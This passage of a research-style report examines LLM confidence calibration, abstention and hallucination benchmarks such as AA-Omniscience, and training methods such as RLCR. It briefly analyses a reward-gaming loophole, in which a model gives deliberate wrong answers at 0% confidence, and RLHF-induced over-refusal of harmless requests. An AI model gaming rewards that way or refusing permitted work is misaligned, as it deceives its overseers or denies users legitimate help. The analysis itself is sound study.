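Post-training also gives a model the role of assistant and separates its messages from the user's, whereas a base model continues any text, whoever wrote it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this separation affects confidence by showing models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message.

All six tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 points when measured by the token probability of "true", 18 points when the models gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points on the same three measures. If the models had merely been flattering users, they would have been less confident in an answer when it appeared as their own.

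In an ordinary conversation, a little of this bias would make sense. A model tends to give the answer it finds most likely, so its having given an answer is some evidence that the answer is right. But here the researchers presented every option in turn as the model's own answer, including ones it would have rejected. Only one of the four options is right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

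The experiment may exaggerate the problem for real users, who mostly see the answer the model prefers. Still, the difference in confidence remained at 8 to 20 points when the test had no answer options. Besides raising average confidence, the effect can make it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence. Some wrong answers received close to 0% confidence when they came from the user and up to 60% when they appeared to be the model's own.

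### Training on correct answers

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) states that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers are systematically overconfident, and that rewarding correctness alone doesn't produce calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked accuracy and confidence while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. On problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, the model's average confidence rose from about 88% to over 98%, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy improved, but calibration got worse.

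The results in *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) point the other way, although the paper presents them differently. Its main subject is *on-policy distillation*, in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student answers a question normally, while the teacher has extra help in its prompt, such as a worked solution. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

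If each answer ends with a stated confidence, the student copies that as well. A confidence of 99% can be reasonable for a teacher that has seen the solution. A student that solves three such problems in ten should output 30%, but it learns to output 99% without the evidence that justified it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the student can't infer the teacher's confidence from the question alone, and that its best estimate would be its own success rate.

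The table shows the effect of the version in which the teacher sees one of the model's own successful attempts. Both models were already chatbots, not base models, before this training.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31% → 81% | 89.7% → 93.5% | 0.587 → 0.157 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 65% → 66% | 97.1% → 97.3% | 0.324 → 0.298 |
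| Olmo 3 7B, science | 34% → 63% | 83.1% → 94.9% | 0.492 → 0.286 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 54% → 68% | 91.1% → 98.5% | 0.367 → 0.314 |

Capability and confidence rose together, as the paper argues. On these tasks, distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy every time, although the paper claims that it makes overconfidence worse. Training the same models with GRPO also lowered calibration error on both tasks, and made the models more likely to state higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one.

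These results are compatible with the rise in overconfidence on contest mathematics, because the gap between confidence and accuracy grows only if confidence rises more than accuracy. When a model's confidence is already 97%, it can rise by at most 3 points, so almost any real improvement in accuracy will narrow the gap. Overconfidence can easily grow when confidence starts lower and the model can't solve most of the problems.

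The paper's case is stronger when models face unfamiliar tasks. Zhang and colleagues took models trained on expert demonstrations of tool use and tested them on chemistry, and tested chemistry-trained models on tool use. In all four cases, calibration error was higher than before any distillation, by 0.005 to 0.082. For Olmo on chemistry, accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.9% while average confidence rose from 83% to 90%.

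Learning from demonstrations had no consistent effect on discrimination, which improved in two cases and worsened in two. The worst case was Qwen3-8B on tool use, where the model's stated confidence after training was almost 100% every time. It gave a right answer strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in only 8.5% of comparisons, down from 39.6%. Most of the other comparisons were probably ties, which this measure counts as failures.

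To show how common the problem is, Zhang and colleagues also tested 12 leading models on chemistry questions. Nine were overconfident by 15 to 50 points, and several had an average confidence of almost 100%. They single out Claude Opus 4.6 as the exception. It answered 83.8% of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of 83.8% and an ECE of 0.027. OpenAI's models were also fairly well calibrated. GPT-5.4 was overconfident by 7 points, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident.

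The paper calls this a "scaling law of miscalibration", but the more accurate models in the set generally had lower calibration errors. Capability also can't fully explain the overconfidence. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all got between 71% and 73% right, but their average confidence was 80%, 87%, 93% and nearly 100%, respectively. Differences in training must account for most of that spread, but the companies don't publish enough to show whether distillation was the cause.

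Reasoning models were also better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval, where a model can work out the right confidence through careful arithmetic. So rewarding correct answers doesn't always make models overconfident, even though nothing in the reward prevents overconfidence.

### Tuning for warmth

Developers also train chatbots to be pleasant. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) isolated this part of post-training in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer while keeping their content, then tuned five finished models, including GPT-4o, on the result.

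The warm models had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjustment for differences between tests and models, warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

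Forgetting alone does not explain the increase in errors after warm tuning, because most of the models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The exception was the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Tuning alone does not explain the increase either. When the researchers tuned two of the models on the same conversations with cold, blunt replies, the changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length only reduced the increase in errors to 6.99 points.

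The study by Ibrahim and colleagues is good evidence that training a model to change its tone can change what it asserts while leaving its knowledge mostly intact. It is only partly relevant to helpfulness, because a helpful answer has to be correct and complete, and a cold answer can be both. The study trained models to imitate rewritten replies, whereas preference training rewards whatever raters like, including accuracy when they can recognize it. It also counted errors without measuring confidence. A warm model that agrees with a sad user's mistake may be showing sycophancy, which is a different fault from overconfidence.

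### Which stage changes what

Average confidence is the easiest of the three to trace. It rises most clearly when training rewards a model for its answers or has it imitate a better-informed teacher. Supervised tuning can also raise it, depending on the examples. Pre-training alone doesn't seem to make models overconfident, so the overconfidence of finished chatbots comes mostly from later training. Whether a rise in confidence makes a model miscalibrated depends on how much the model learns at the same time.

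No post-training stage has a consistent effect on discrimination. It barely changed in Leng's experiments and improved with GRPO in Zhang's. Distillation improved it in some cases and worsened it in others. The one reported collapse, in Nemotron, was measured on too few questions to be reliable.

Willingness to answer is the hardest to assign, because these experiments barely measured it. The multiple-choice tests forced the models to pick an option. Matta and colleagues discarded refusals before calculating their scores. A model that learned to decline its hardest questions could therefore have looked better calibrated even if its confidence had not changed.

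Post-training can almost certainly move the answering threshold, since developers train refusals directly. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing requests known to be safe and answerable. It also warned that RLHF could make the model too cautious, leading it to refuse harmless requests or hedge excessively. Post-training can therefore make a model answer more or less often. But those rewards concerned harm, and a model can learn to refuse dangerous requests without learning to say "I don't know". Post-training could at least partly explain the drop in avoidance that Zhou and colleagues found between older and newer models.

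## Wrong answers and abstentions in current models

Some newer benchmarks accept "I don't know" as a reply and so can record when a finished chatbot declines to answer. Their results don't fit the idea that models become less likely to decline as they become more capable. In November 2025, Google's best model gave wrong answers to about 40% of the questions on one such benchmark. A year later, on a revised set of questions, Google's best model got slightly more answers right and fewer than 5% wrong.

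### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At launch it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Error rates on the benchmark are therefore probably much higher than in everyday use.

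Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. The prompt asks for just the answer but tells models to be clear if they don't know it, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies with each grade, and $N$ is their total, the scores are

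$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{N}\qquad\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}\qquad\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{N}$$

The net score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one and gives zero for anything else. With that penalty, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The prompt doesn't mention the penalty, so the benchmark measures a model's default caution, not how well it follows a stated rule.

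The grading gives almost no credit for coarser answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct, which scores zero, the same as an abstention. Another question asks which version of a software library introduced a feature, and "1.5" counts as wrong because the full answer is "1.5.0". The grader's instructions also describe a reply in which the model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment but suggests two philosophers. That reply counts as not attempted, even though one of the two is right. AA-Omniscience can therefore show whether a model answers, but not whether it chooses a sensible level of precision.

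### Why the hallucination rate misleads

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. It ignores the right answers, so a model can have a high rate and still make few errors. Two short calculations give wrong answers as a share of all questions:

$$\frac{i}{N}=\text{hallucination rate}\times(1-\text{accuracy})=\text{accuracy}-\frac{\text{net score}}{100}$$

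At launch, GPT-5 with reasoning effort set to high answered 39% of the questions correctly. Of the other 61%, it answered 81% wrongly (its hallucination rate), so about 49% of all its replies were wrong.

The table gives the same breakdown for six models. The first four rows come from the launch version and the last two from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of 1 November 2026. Artificial Analysis publishes some of these figures for each model, and the rest follow from the formulas. "Neither" covers abstentions and partially correct answers.

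| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

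Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 each gave wrong answers to about 22% of their questions, but their hallucination rates are 26% and 69%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model missed, including those it declined to answer. Haiku missed 84% of its questions and declined to answer most of those, while Fable missed only 32%.

Learning more can even raise a model's rate. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. Its rate is 20 out of the 60 questions it did not get right, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on, its rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%, although it makes no new errors.

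News reports often lead with the rate. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91% and almost always bluffed when it didn't know something. That description is fair, but a reader could easily think that nine in ten of the model's answers were false, when the rate covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the model's accuracy as 54%, so it answered about 42% of all questions wrongly. GPT-5 (high) had a lower rate but gave more wrong answers.

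A low rate can also mislead, because a model gets one by declining nearly everything it doesn't know, which doesn't require knowing much. For much of 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed on the original questions was 1%, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. On version 1.1, the lowest is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's net score isn't among the top three, so it can't be above 46. Together, that limit and the 4% rate imply that Argon got at most about 48% of the questions right, at least about 20 points fewer than Fable 5.1.

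The net score has a different weakness. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth among the 36 models at launch. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

### The strongest models

Scores from the two versions of the benchmark are hard to compare. For version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, corrected others and added new ones. It also switched to a different grading model. Most models score lower as a result, but Fable 5.1 (max) went from 67% to 68% in accuracy and from 43 to 46 in net score.

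On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. The choice between Carbon and Fable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The table shows their scores recalculated for other penalties, assuming their answers would stay the same.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) |
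|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point for an error, which would give the two models almost the same score. With a penalty of 3 points, Fable's score would fall almost to zero. Per 100 questions, Fable gave about 27 more answers that counted as right or wrong than the other model did, and on net only about a third of the extra answers were right. Such guesses are useful in a brainstorming session, but not when someone has to act on each answer.

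Fable's scores also include answers from another model. When Fable declines a request because of Anthropic's safety policies, another Claude model can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened with the earlier Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' main index, mostly science questions, and that Artificial Analysis counted the substitute's answers.

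The ranking of developers by hallucination rate has almost reversed in a year. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates at launch, while the rates for GPT-5 (high) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times Haiku's. Now Google's models have the two lowest rates, and Fable's is about 69%. Part of the change comes from how the rate is calculated, as the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly that it gets wrong rather than declines to answer. Fable fails fewer questions than Claude 4.1 Opus did and also gets fewer wrong.

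Google's improvement is harder to explain that way. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 in November 2025, with an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. It therefore got about 53% of the questions right and 40% wrong. It gave about as many wrong answers as Grok 4 and led only because it gave more right ones. Carbon gets 59% right and under 5% wrong on questions that most models find harder. Accuracy rose by only about 6 points, so better knowledge can't account for most of the drop in errors. Carbon must also be declining many questions that Gemini 3 Pro would have guessed at.

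Anthropic's recent models changed less. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5 with 65% accuracy and a net score of 43, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Fable 5.1 had 67% accuracy and the same net score, so about 24% were wrong. These figures are consistent with the newer model answering four more questions per hundred and getting half of them right, although rounding could explain much of the difference. The hallucination rate rose from about 63% to 73% even though the net score stayed the same.

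Artificial Analysis has since tested three newer models on its Intelligence Index, which averages nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model first, with a score of 65. The company's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Neon third, with 61, behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

We can tell little from these totals about whether the newer models guess. AA-Omniscience accounts for 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. A model with the worst possible hallucination rate would lose only 5 points out of 100 and could easily make them up elsewhere. Oddly, if a model with Fable 5.1's figures correctly answered a question it had previously abstained on, its hallucination rate would rise enough to cancel the gain in accuracy.

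### Effort and size

More reasoning effort makes little difference near the highest settings. Between Claude Opus 5's top two settings, xhigh and max, accuracy rose from 60% to 61% and the net score from 35 to 37, so the share of wrong answers fell from about 25% to 24%. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 56% at high effort to 57% at xhigh, according to Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra's net score fell from 44 to 43 between the same settings. Changes this small could come from rounding, and the difference between no reasoning and some could still be larger.

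The size comparison covers only open models because the leading companies don't publish parameter counts. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were clearly more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than the larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was only 51%, and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also outscored some larger models.

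If the hallucination rate stays flat as models get larger and more accurate, the larger models still make fewer errors. Suppose two models both have a rate of 60%, and one gets 20% of the questions right while the other gets 40%. The less accurate model answers 48% of all questions wrongly and the more accurate one 36%. The launch results therefore show that larger models answer more questions correctly, but don't reliably abstain on a larger share of the rest. The results also don't show that size makes models more willing to guess.

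### Equal scores and unequal errors

Two small models show how much the willingness to answer can vary. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for overviews of random entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each overview was to include three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic check compared each reply with a description of the subject to see whether the model was writing about the right thing.

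| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Reply matched the subject | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Reply didn't match the subject | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Abstained | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Requested facts right, out of all questions | about 18% | about 19% |
| Weighted accuracy | 28.9% | 19.5% |

The two models recognized the subject equally often, and the facts they stated were right about equally often. But Gemma hallucinated on nearly twice as many questions because it hardly ever abstained. Llama's lead in weighted accuracy comes almost entirely from the scoring rule, which gives one point for an abstention and up to three for an answer. Under this rule, abstaining scores better whenever a model would get fewer than one of the three facts right on average.

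Robertson and colleagues conclude that the two models have equally broad knowledge, but this may slightly underestimate Llama. Gemma answered 29 more questions per hundred but recognized no more subjects. If their knowledge were equally broad, Llama must have declined only questions it would have got wrong, and few models assess their own knowledge that accurately. Llama would probably have recognized a few more subjects if it had been made to answer. The automatic check is also imperfect, agreeing with human judges 79% of the time.

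Abstention rose between two generations of OpenAI's models, from 0.3% of the questions for GPT-4.1 to 10% for GPT-5, and from 0.4% for GPT-4.1-mini to 50% for GPT-5-mini. When they did answer, the newer models wrote about the wrong subject less often (8% of the time for both, compared with 11% for GPT-4.1 and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini). GPT-5 therefore looks fairly careful on this test, even though it guessed constantly on AA-Omniscience. This may be partly because a model only has to recognize a subject to pass the matching check, whereas AA-Omniscience requires an exact and obscure fact.

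### Questions with no right answer

Researchers who ask about invented subjects don't have to account for which model knows more. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real terms and names. They kept only those that never appeared in a text collection of more than two trillion tokens. Any reply that treats such a concept as real is a hallucination, so the hallucination rate is the share of questions on which a model doesn't abstain.

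Six small open models answered the full set. Gemma 3 12B hallucinated on 73.3% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 7.3%. When Jung and Gonen asked directly whether a concept existed, the six models wrongly accepted it 16% of the time on average, but this rose to 33% when they asked what the concept meant.

The gap was larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also answered a smaller set. When asked whether invented terms existed, it failed to reject only 3% of them, but when asked what they meant, it explained 35% of them. It could evidently recognize most of these terms as suspicious but didn't always use that ability when a question assumed they existed. This resembles the failure of control that Nguyen and colleagues described.

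Jung and Gonen asked eight models about common real concepts as well as invented ones, to test whether the models that abstain most on invented concepts simply abstain a lot. Most models abstained much more on the invented concepts, so they were distinguishing between the two. But the models with the best scores, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real concepts than the others did, so some of their success seems to reflect general caution.

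Some of that caution is sensible. Many abstentions on real concepts were replies that the question didn't apply, for example that a concept had no particular place of origin.

Larger models weren't always more cautious in this test either. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models generally did better up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model did worse. When asked where invented events and other named things were located, it hallucinated on 43% of the questions, compared with 16% for the 14B model. On the same questions, Llama 3 hallucinated on 4% at 8B and 36% at 70B. These questions had no correct answers, so the larger models' extra errors can't come from attempting questions they could mostly answer. This is some evidence that the largest models have a lower threshold for answering, but only two families show it, and the models within each family also differ in training.

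Jung and Gonen also varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. When the model was asked what invented terms meant, its hallucination rate fell from 55% at low effort to 41% at medium. However, they counted only replies that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of space before giving one. If this tended to happen on the questions it was least likely to decline, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

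Abstentions can contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found invented or incorrect information in 11 of them, usually about a related concept. For example, an abstention about one disease might include a wrong description of a similar one. Benchmarks that count every abstention as harmless miss these errors.

### Threshold, discrimination and stated confidence

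Of the answers graded right or wrong on AA-Omniscience, about 93% of Carbon's are right, compared with 76% of Fable 5.1's. Carbon could be more accurate because it requires more confidence before answering, or because its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. The net score can't distinguish these explanations because it measures each model at only one confidence threshold. If Fable withheld its least confident answers until it answered as few questions as Carbon, it might or might not match Carbon's accuracy. To find out, testers would have to make both models answer every question and rank each model's answers by confidence.

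The rankings also can't show why one model is more cautious than another, because the companies don't disclose how they trained their models. But Carbon has the best net score and one of the lowest hallucination rates, which shows that a highly capable model needn't guess often.

None of these scores measures whether a model's stated confidence is calibrated. AA-Omniscience prompts models to reply with just the answer, so a model that is 55% confident in an answer and one that is 99% confident in it give the same reply and get the same score.

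Artificial Analysis already asks models for a confidence score with every answer on another test, HLE-Diamond, which consists of 1,000 cleaned-up questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The request is part of the test's official prompt, but Artificial Analysis reports only the share of answers that are correct.

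## Training models to match precision to confidence

To test whether boldness comes with capability or depends on training, researchers have taken one model and changed only its training. They have done this for both kinds of boldness, the specificity of an answer and the confidence the model assigns to it.

### Answers at several grains

In 2023, ChatGPT gave three different birthdays for Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester. All three were wrong, but each had the right year, 1958. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduces GRANOLA-EQ, a benchmark that gives credit for less precise correct answers, such as the year. Each of its 12,452 questions has a list of correct answers, about three on average, ordered from most to least precise. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England.

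The benchmark has two scores. Accuracy counts an answer as right if it matches anything on the list. Informativeness depends on which entry it matches, with the $i$-th entry earning

$$e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the three birthplaces score 1, 0.61 and 0.37. Wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero, so abstaining never scores higher than answering.

Yona and colleagues also proposed DRAG, a method for producing coarser answers. It samples several answers to a question and has a language model state what they have in common, or reply "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. In the Bils example, it should return "1958".

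They tested DRAG on two sizes of PaLM 2, a 2023 model. Counting coarser answers as correct raised measured accuracy by about 5 percentage points for ordinary answers and by nearly 20 for DRAG's. Both gains come from grading the same answers more leniently, so the 20 points don't measure how much more often DRAG made the models right.

| | Ordinary answers | DRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the finest level | about 45% | about 37% |
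| Right at a coarser level | 5% | 20% |
| Wrong | 50% | about 36% |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 7% |

Per hundred questions, DRAG avoided about 14 errors but lost about 8 exact answers. On these figures, it is more informative only if an answer one step coarser is worth more than about half an exact one.

For obscure subjects, exact accuracy fell steeply while accuracy at any level of detail held up. Yona and colleagues conclude that models have coarse knowledge even of rare subjects. That is plausible, but coarse answers are also easier to guess. As they acknowledge, a model could answer "Russia" just because a person's name sounds Russian.

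### Training a model to choose the grain

DRAG has to sample several answers for each question. Ellinger and Groh instead trained models to choose how precise to be in a single answer. Their main questions were about when and where 1,640 prominent people were born and died.

To build the training data, the researchers asked a model each question 20 times and looked for the most precise value that at least 16 answers agreed on. If the answers gave different days but 17 gave the year 1879, the training answer was "1879". If no value reached 16, it was "I don't know". These training answers did not depend on the true date or place, so the model learned to give the answers it already gave consistently. The researchers also added a few questions on other subjects, such as who founded a company. For these, the training answer was the most precise true answer that the model assigned a higher probability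 than 20 wrong ones.

The training answers therefore differed between models. For LFM2.5, with 1.2 billion parameters, 89 were full dates and 748 were "I don't know". For Gemma 4, with 31 billion, 1,318 were full dates and 105 were "I don't know". The other two models, Ministral 3 3B and Qwen3.5-9B, fell in between.

A right answer earned between 0 and 1 point depending on how informative it was, a wrong answer lost a point, and "I don't know" scored zero. A model can therefore raise its score just by being vaguer about everything. For example, if it can correctly give the full date for 50 people but only the year for another 50, it scores higher by giving just the year for all 100 than by giving a full date for all 100.

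| Policy | Score on 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Always give a full date | 0 |
| Always give the year | 54 |
| Give the full date when it is known, otherwise the year | 77 |

A model can score above 0 just by becoming vaguer, but to score above 54 it has to be vaguer on the right questions. Ellinger and Groh therefore compared each trained model with its untrained version, with the untrained version's more precise answers all reduced to one fixed level of precision. They chose the level that scored best on the test questions, which made this baseline harder to beat. The table gives scores per 100 questions.

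| Model | Dates: untrained | Dates: best fixed level | Dates: trained | Places: untrained | Places: best fixed level | Places: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | −34.1 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 | −12.0 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 | −19.3 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

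The three smaller models beat the fixed level on both kinds of question. The advantage was statistically clear in three of the six cases, for Ministral on dates and for LFM2.5 and Qwen on places.

The fixed level is at a disadvantage, though, because it can't replace a bad answer with "I don't know". For the smaller models it scored below zero on places, so declining every question would have scored higher. Ministral improved on places largely by declining to answer. The paper's figures imply that it answered essentially every place question before training and declined about 62% of them afterwards. It got 32% of all place questions right and 6% wrong, mostly with answers as coarse as a country or continent.

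Qwen's results on dates better illustrate choosing how precise an answer to give. Its wrong answers fell from 39% to about 20%, while its total credit for right answers fell only from 59 to 57 points per 100 questions. If errors carried no penalty, the training would have slightly lowered Qwen's score on dates and lowered all four models' scores on places.

A control experiment with LFM2.5 suggests that the gains came from the training answers. After training on its own ordinary answers, reworded in the same way, the model got 13% of the dates right, about the same as before. After training on the values its samples agreed on, it got 58% right.

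Gemma did worse than the fixed level on dates, probably because its samples agreed too easily. Agreement measures a model's confidence, but samples can agree on a wrong answer. Before training, Gemma got fewer dates right than Qwen (50% against 61%), yet its samples agreed on a full date more often. All 20 of its samples gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893.

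A stricter rule might have helped. On a separate set of date questions, requiring all 20 samples to agree would have raised the score of Gemma's training answers from 26 to 36 points. Ellinger and Groh didn't retrain the model to check. The study also included only one large model, so we can't tell whether its size was the problem.

### Where the gains failed to carry over

Ellinger and Groh then asked about relations that the training had left out, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. All four models gave more correct answers after training. Qwen's accuracy rose from 20% to 53%, and Gemma's from 25% to 36%.

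Some of these answers give very little information. Before training, LFM2.5 named Jean Racine as the author of *Henriade*, which Voltaire wrote. After training, it answered "a French author". Ellinger and Groh compared the models' answers with generic replies such as "an author". They ranked right answers above abstentions, abstentions above wrong answers, and more specific right answers above less specific ones. The generic replies won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained.

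By the same ranking, the three smaller models gave better answers after training, but Gemma gave worse ones. In 916 of the 1,103 cases where Gemma's answer was better before training, the trained model gave a wrong answer to a question it had previously declined. The same procedure made Ministral more cautious about places but made Gemma less cautious on these new questions.

The link between confidence and precision carried over more reliably. On three sets of new questions, including SimpleQA, all four models were more likely to give a coarser answer when the untrained model's token probabilities were low. Low confidence multiplied the odds of a coarser answer by about 11 for Qwen on the new relations, but by only 1.3 for LFM2.5 on SimpleQA.

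### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also give a precise answer and state how unsure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called RLCR. It adds a Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence. With 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

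$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so the expected score for a given answer is highest when the stated confidence is accurate. The other term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.36 when the model states 60% confidence and about 0.24 when it states 95%.

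The researchers trained copies of the Qwen2.5-7B base model with and without the confidence term. The questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs for two thirds of the questions.

| | Before training | Reward for correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, trained task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
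| AUROC, trained task | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, six other tests | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, six other tests | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The two trained copies started from the same model and reached almost the same accuracy, but one had 12 times the calibration error of the other. The added capability therefore didn't make overconfidence unavoidable. The experiment doesn't show whether rewards affect how confident a model must be before it answers or how specific its answers are, because the models always gave an answer and had no incentive to make it less specific.

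RLCR lowered accuracy on the trained task by about one point. It also made responses longer, averaging 249 tokens rather than 92, because the model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error was 0.09. Prompting the correctness-only model to write such an analysis barely reduced its error, to 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward.

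Calibration was much weaker on the other tests. The missing paragraphs may have made the trained task unusually easy to judge, because a model can detect when the text lacks the information it needs but has no similar cue when a question asks about an obscure fact.

### Wrong answers with low confidence

One objection to rewarding calibration is that a model could become perfectly calibrated by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence. The table shows the expected reward for three possible answers to one question, assuming the model states its confidence accurately.

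| Answer | Chance of being right | Brier term only | Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Second-best guess | 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Deliberate error | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The deliberate error is the best choice under the Brier term alone, but adding the reward for correctness makes it the worst. This reply to the objection depends on the scoring rule and on the weight given to each term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier penalty can't exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no limit and can outweigh the point for a right answer. If a developer counted the Brier term twice, the expected reward would be $2p^2-p$, and a deliberate error would again beat any guess with less than a 50% chance of being right.

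In *Scaling with Confidence*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards on mathematics, science and logic problems. Each cell shows accuracy followed by expected calibration error (ECE).

| Reward | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.3%, 0.448 | 37.2%, 0.134 |
| Correctness only | 66.6%, 0.285 | 45.9%, 0.463 |
| Brier term only | 55.0%, 0.075 | 13.1%, 0.060 |
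| RLCR | 65.1%, 0.109 | 43.3%, 0.072 |
| C3RL | 64.4%, 0.076 | 49.1%, 0.142 |

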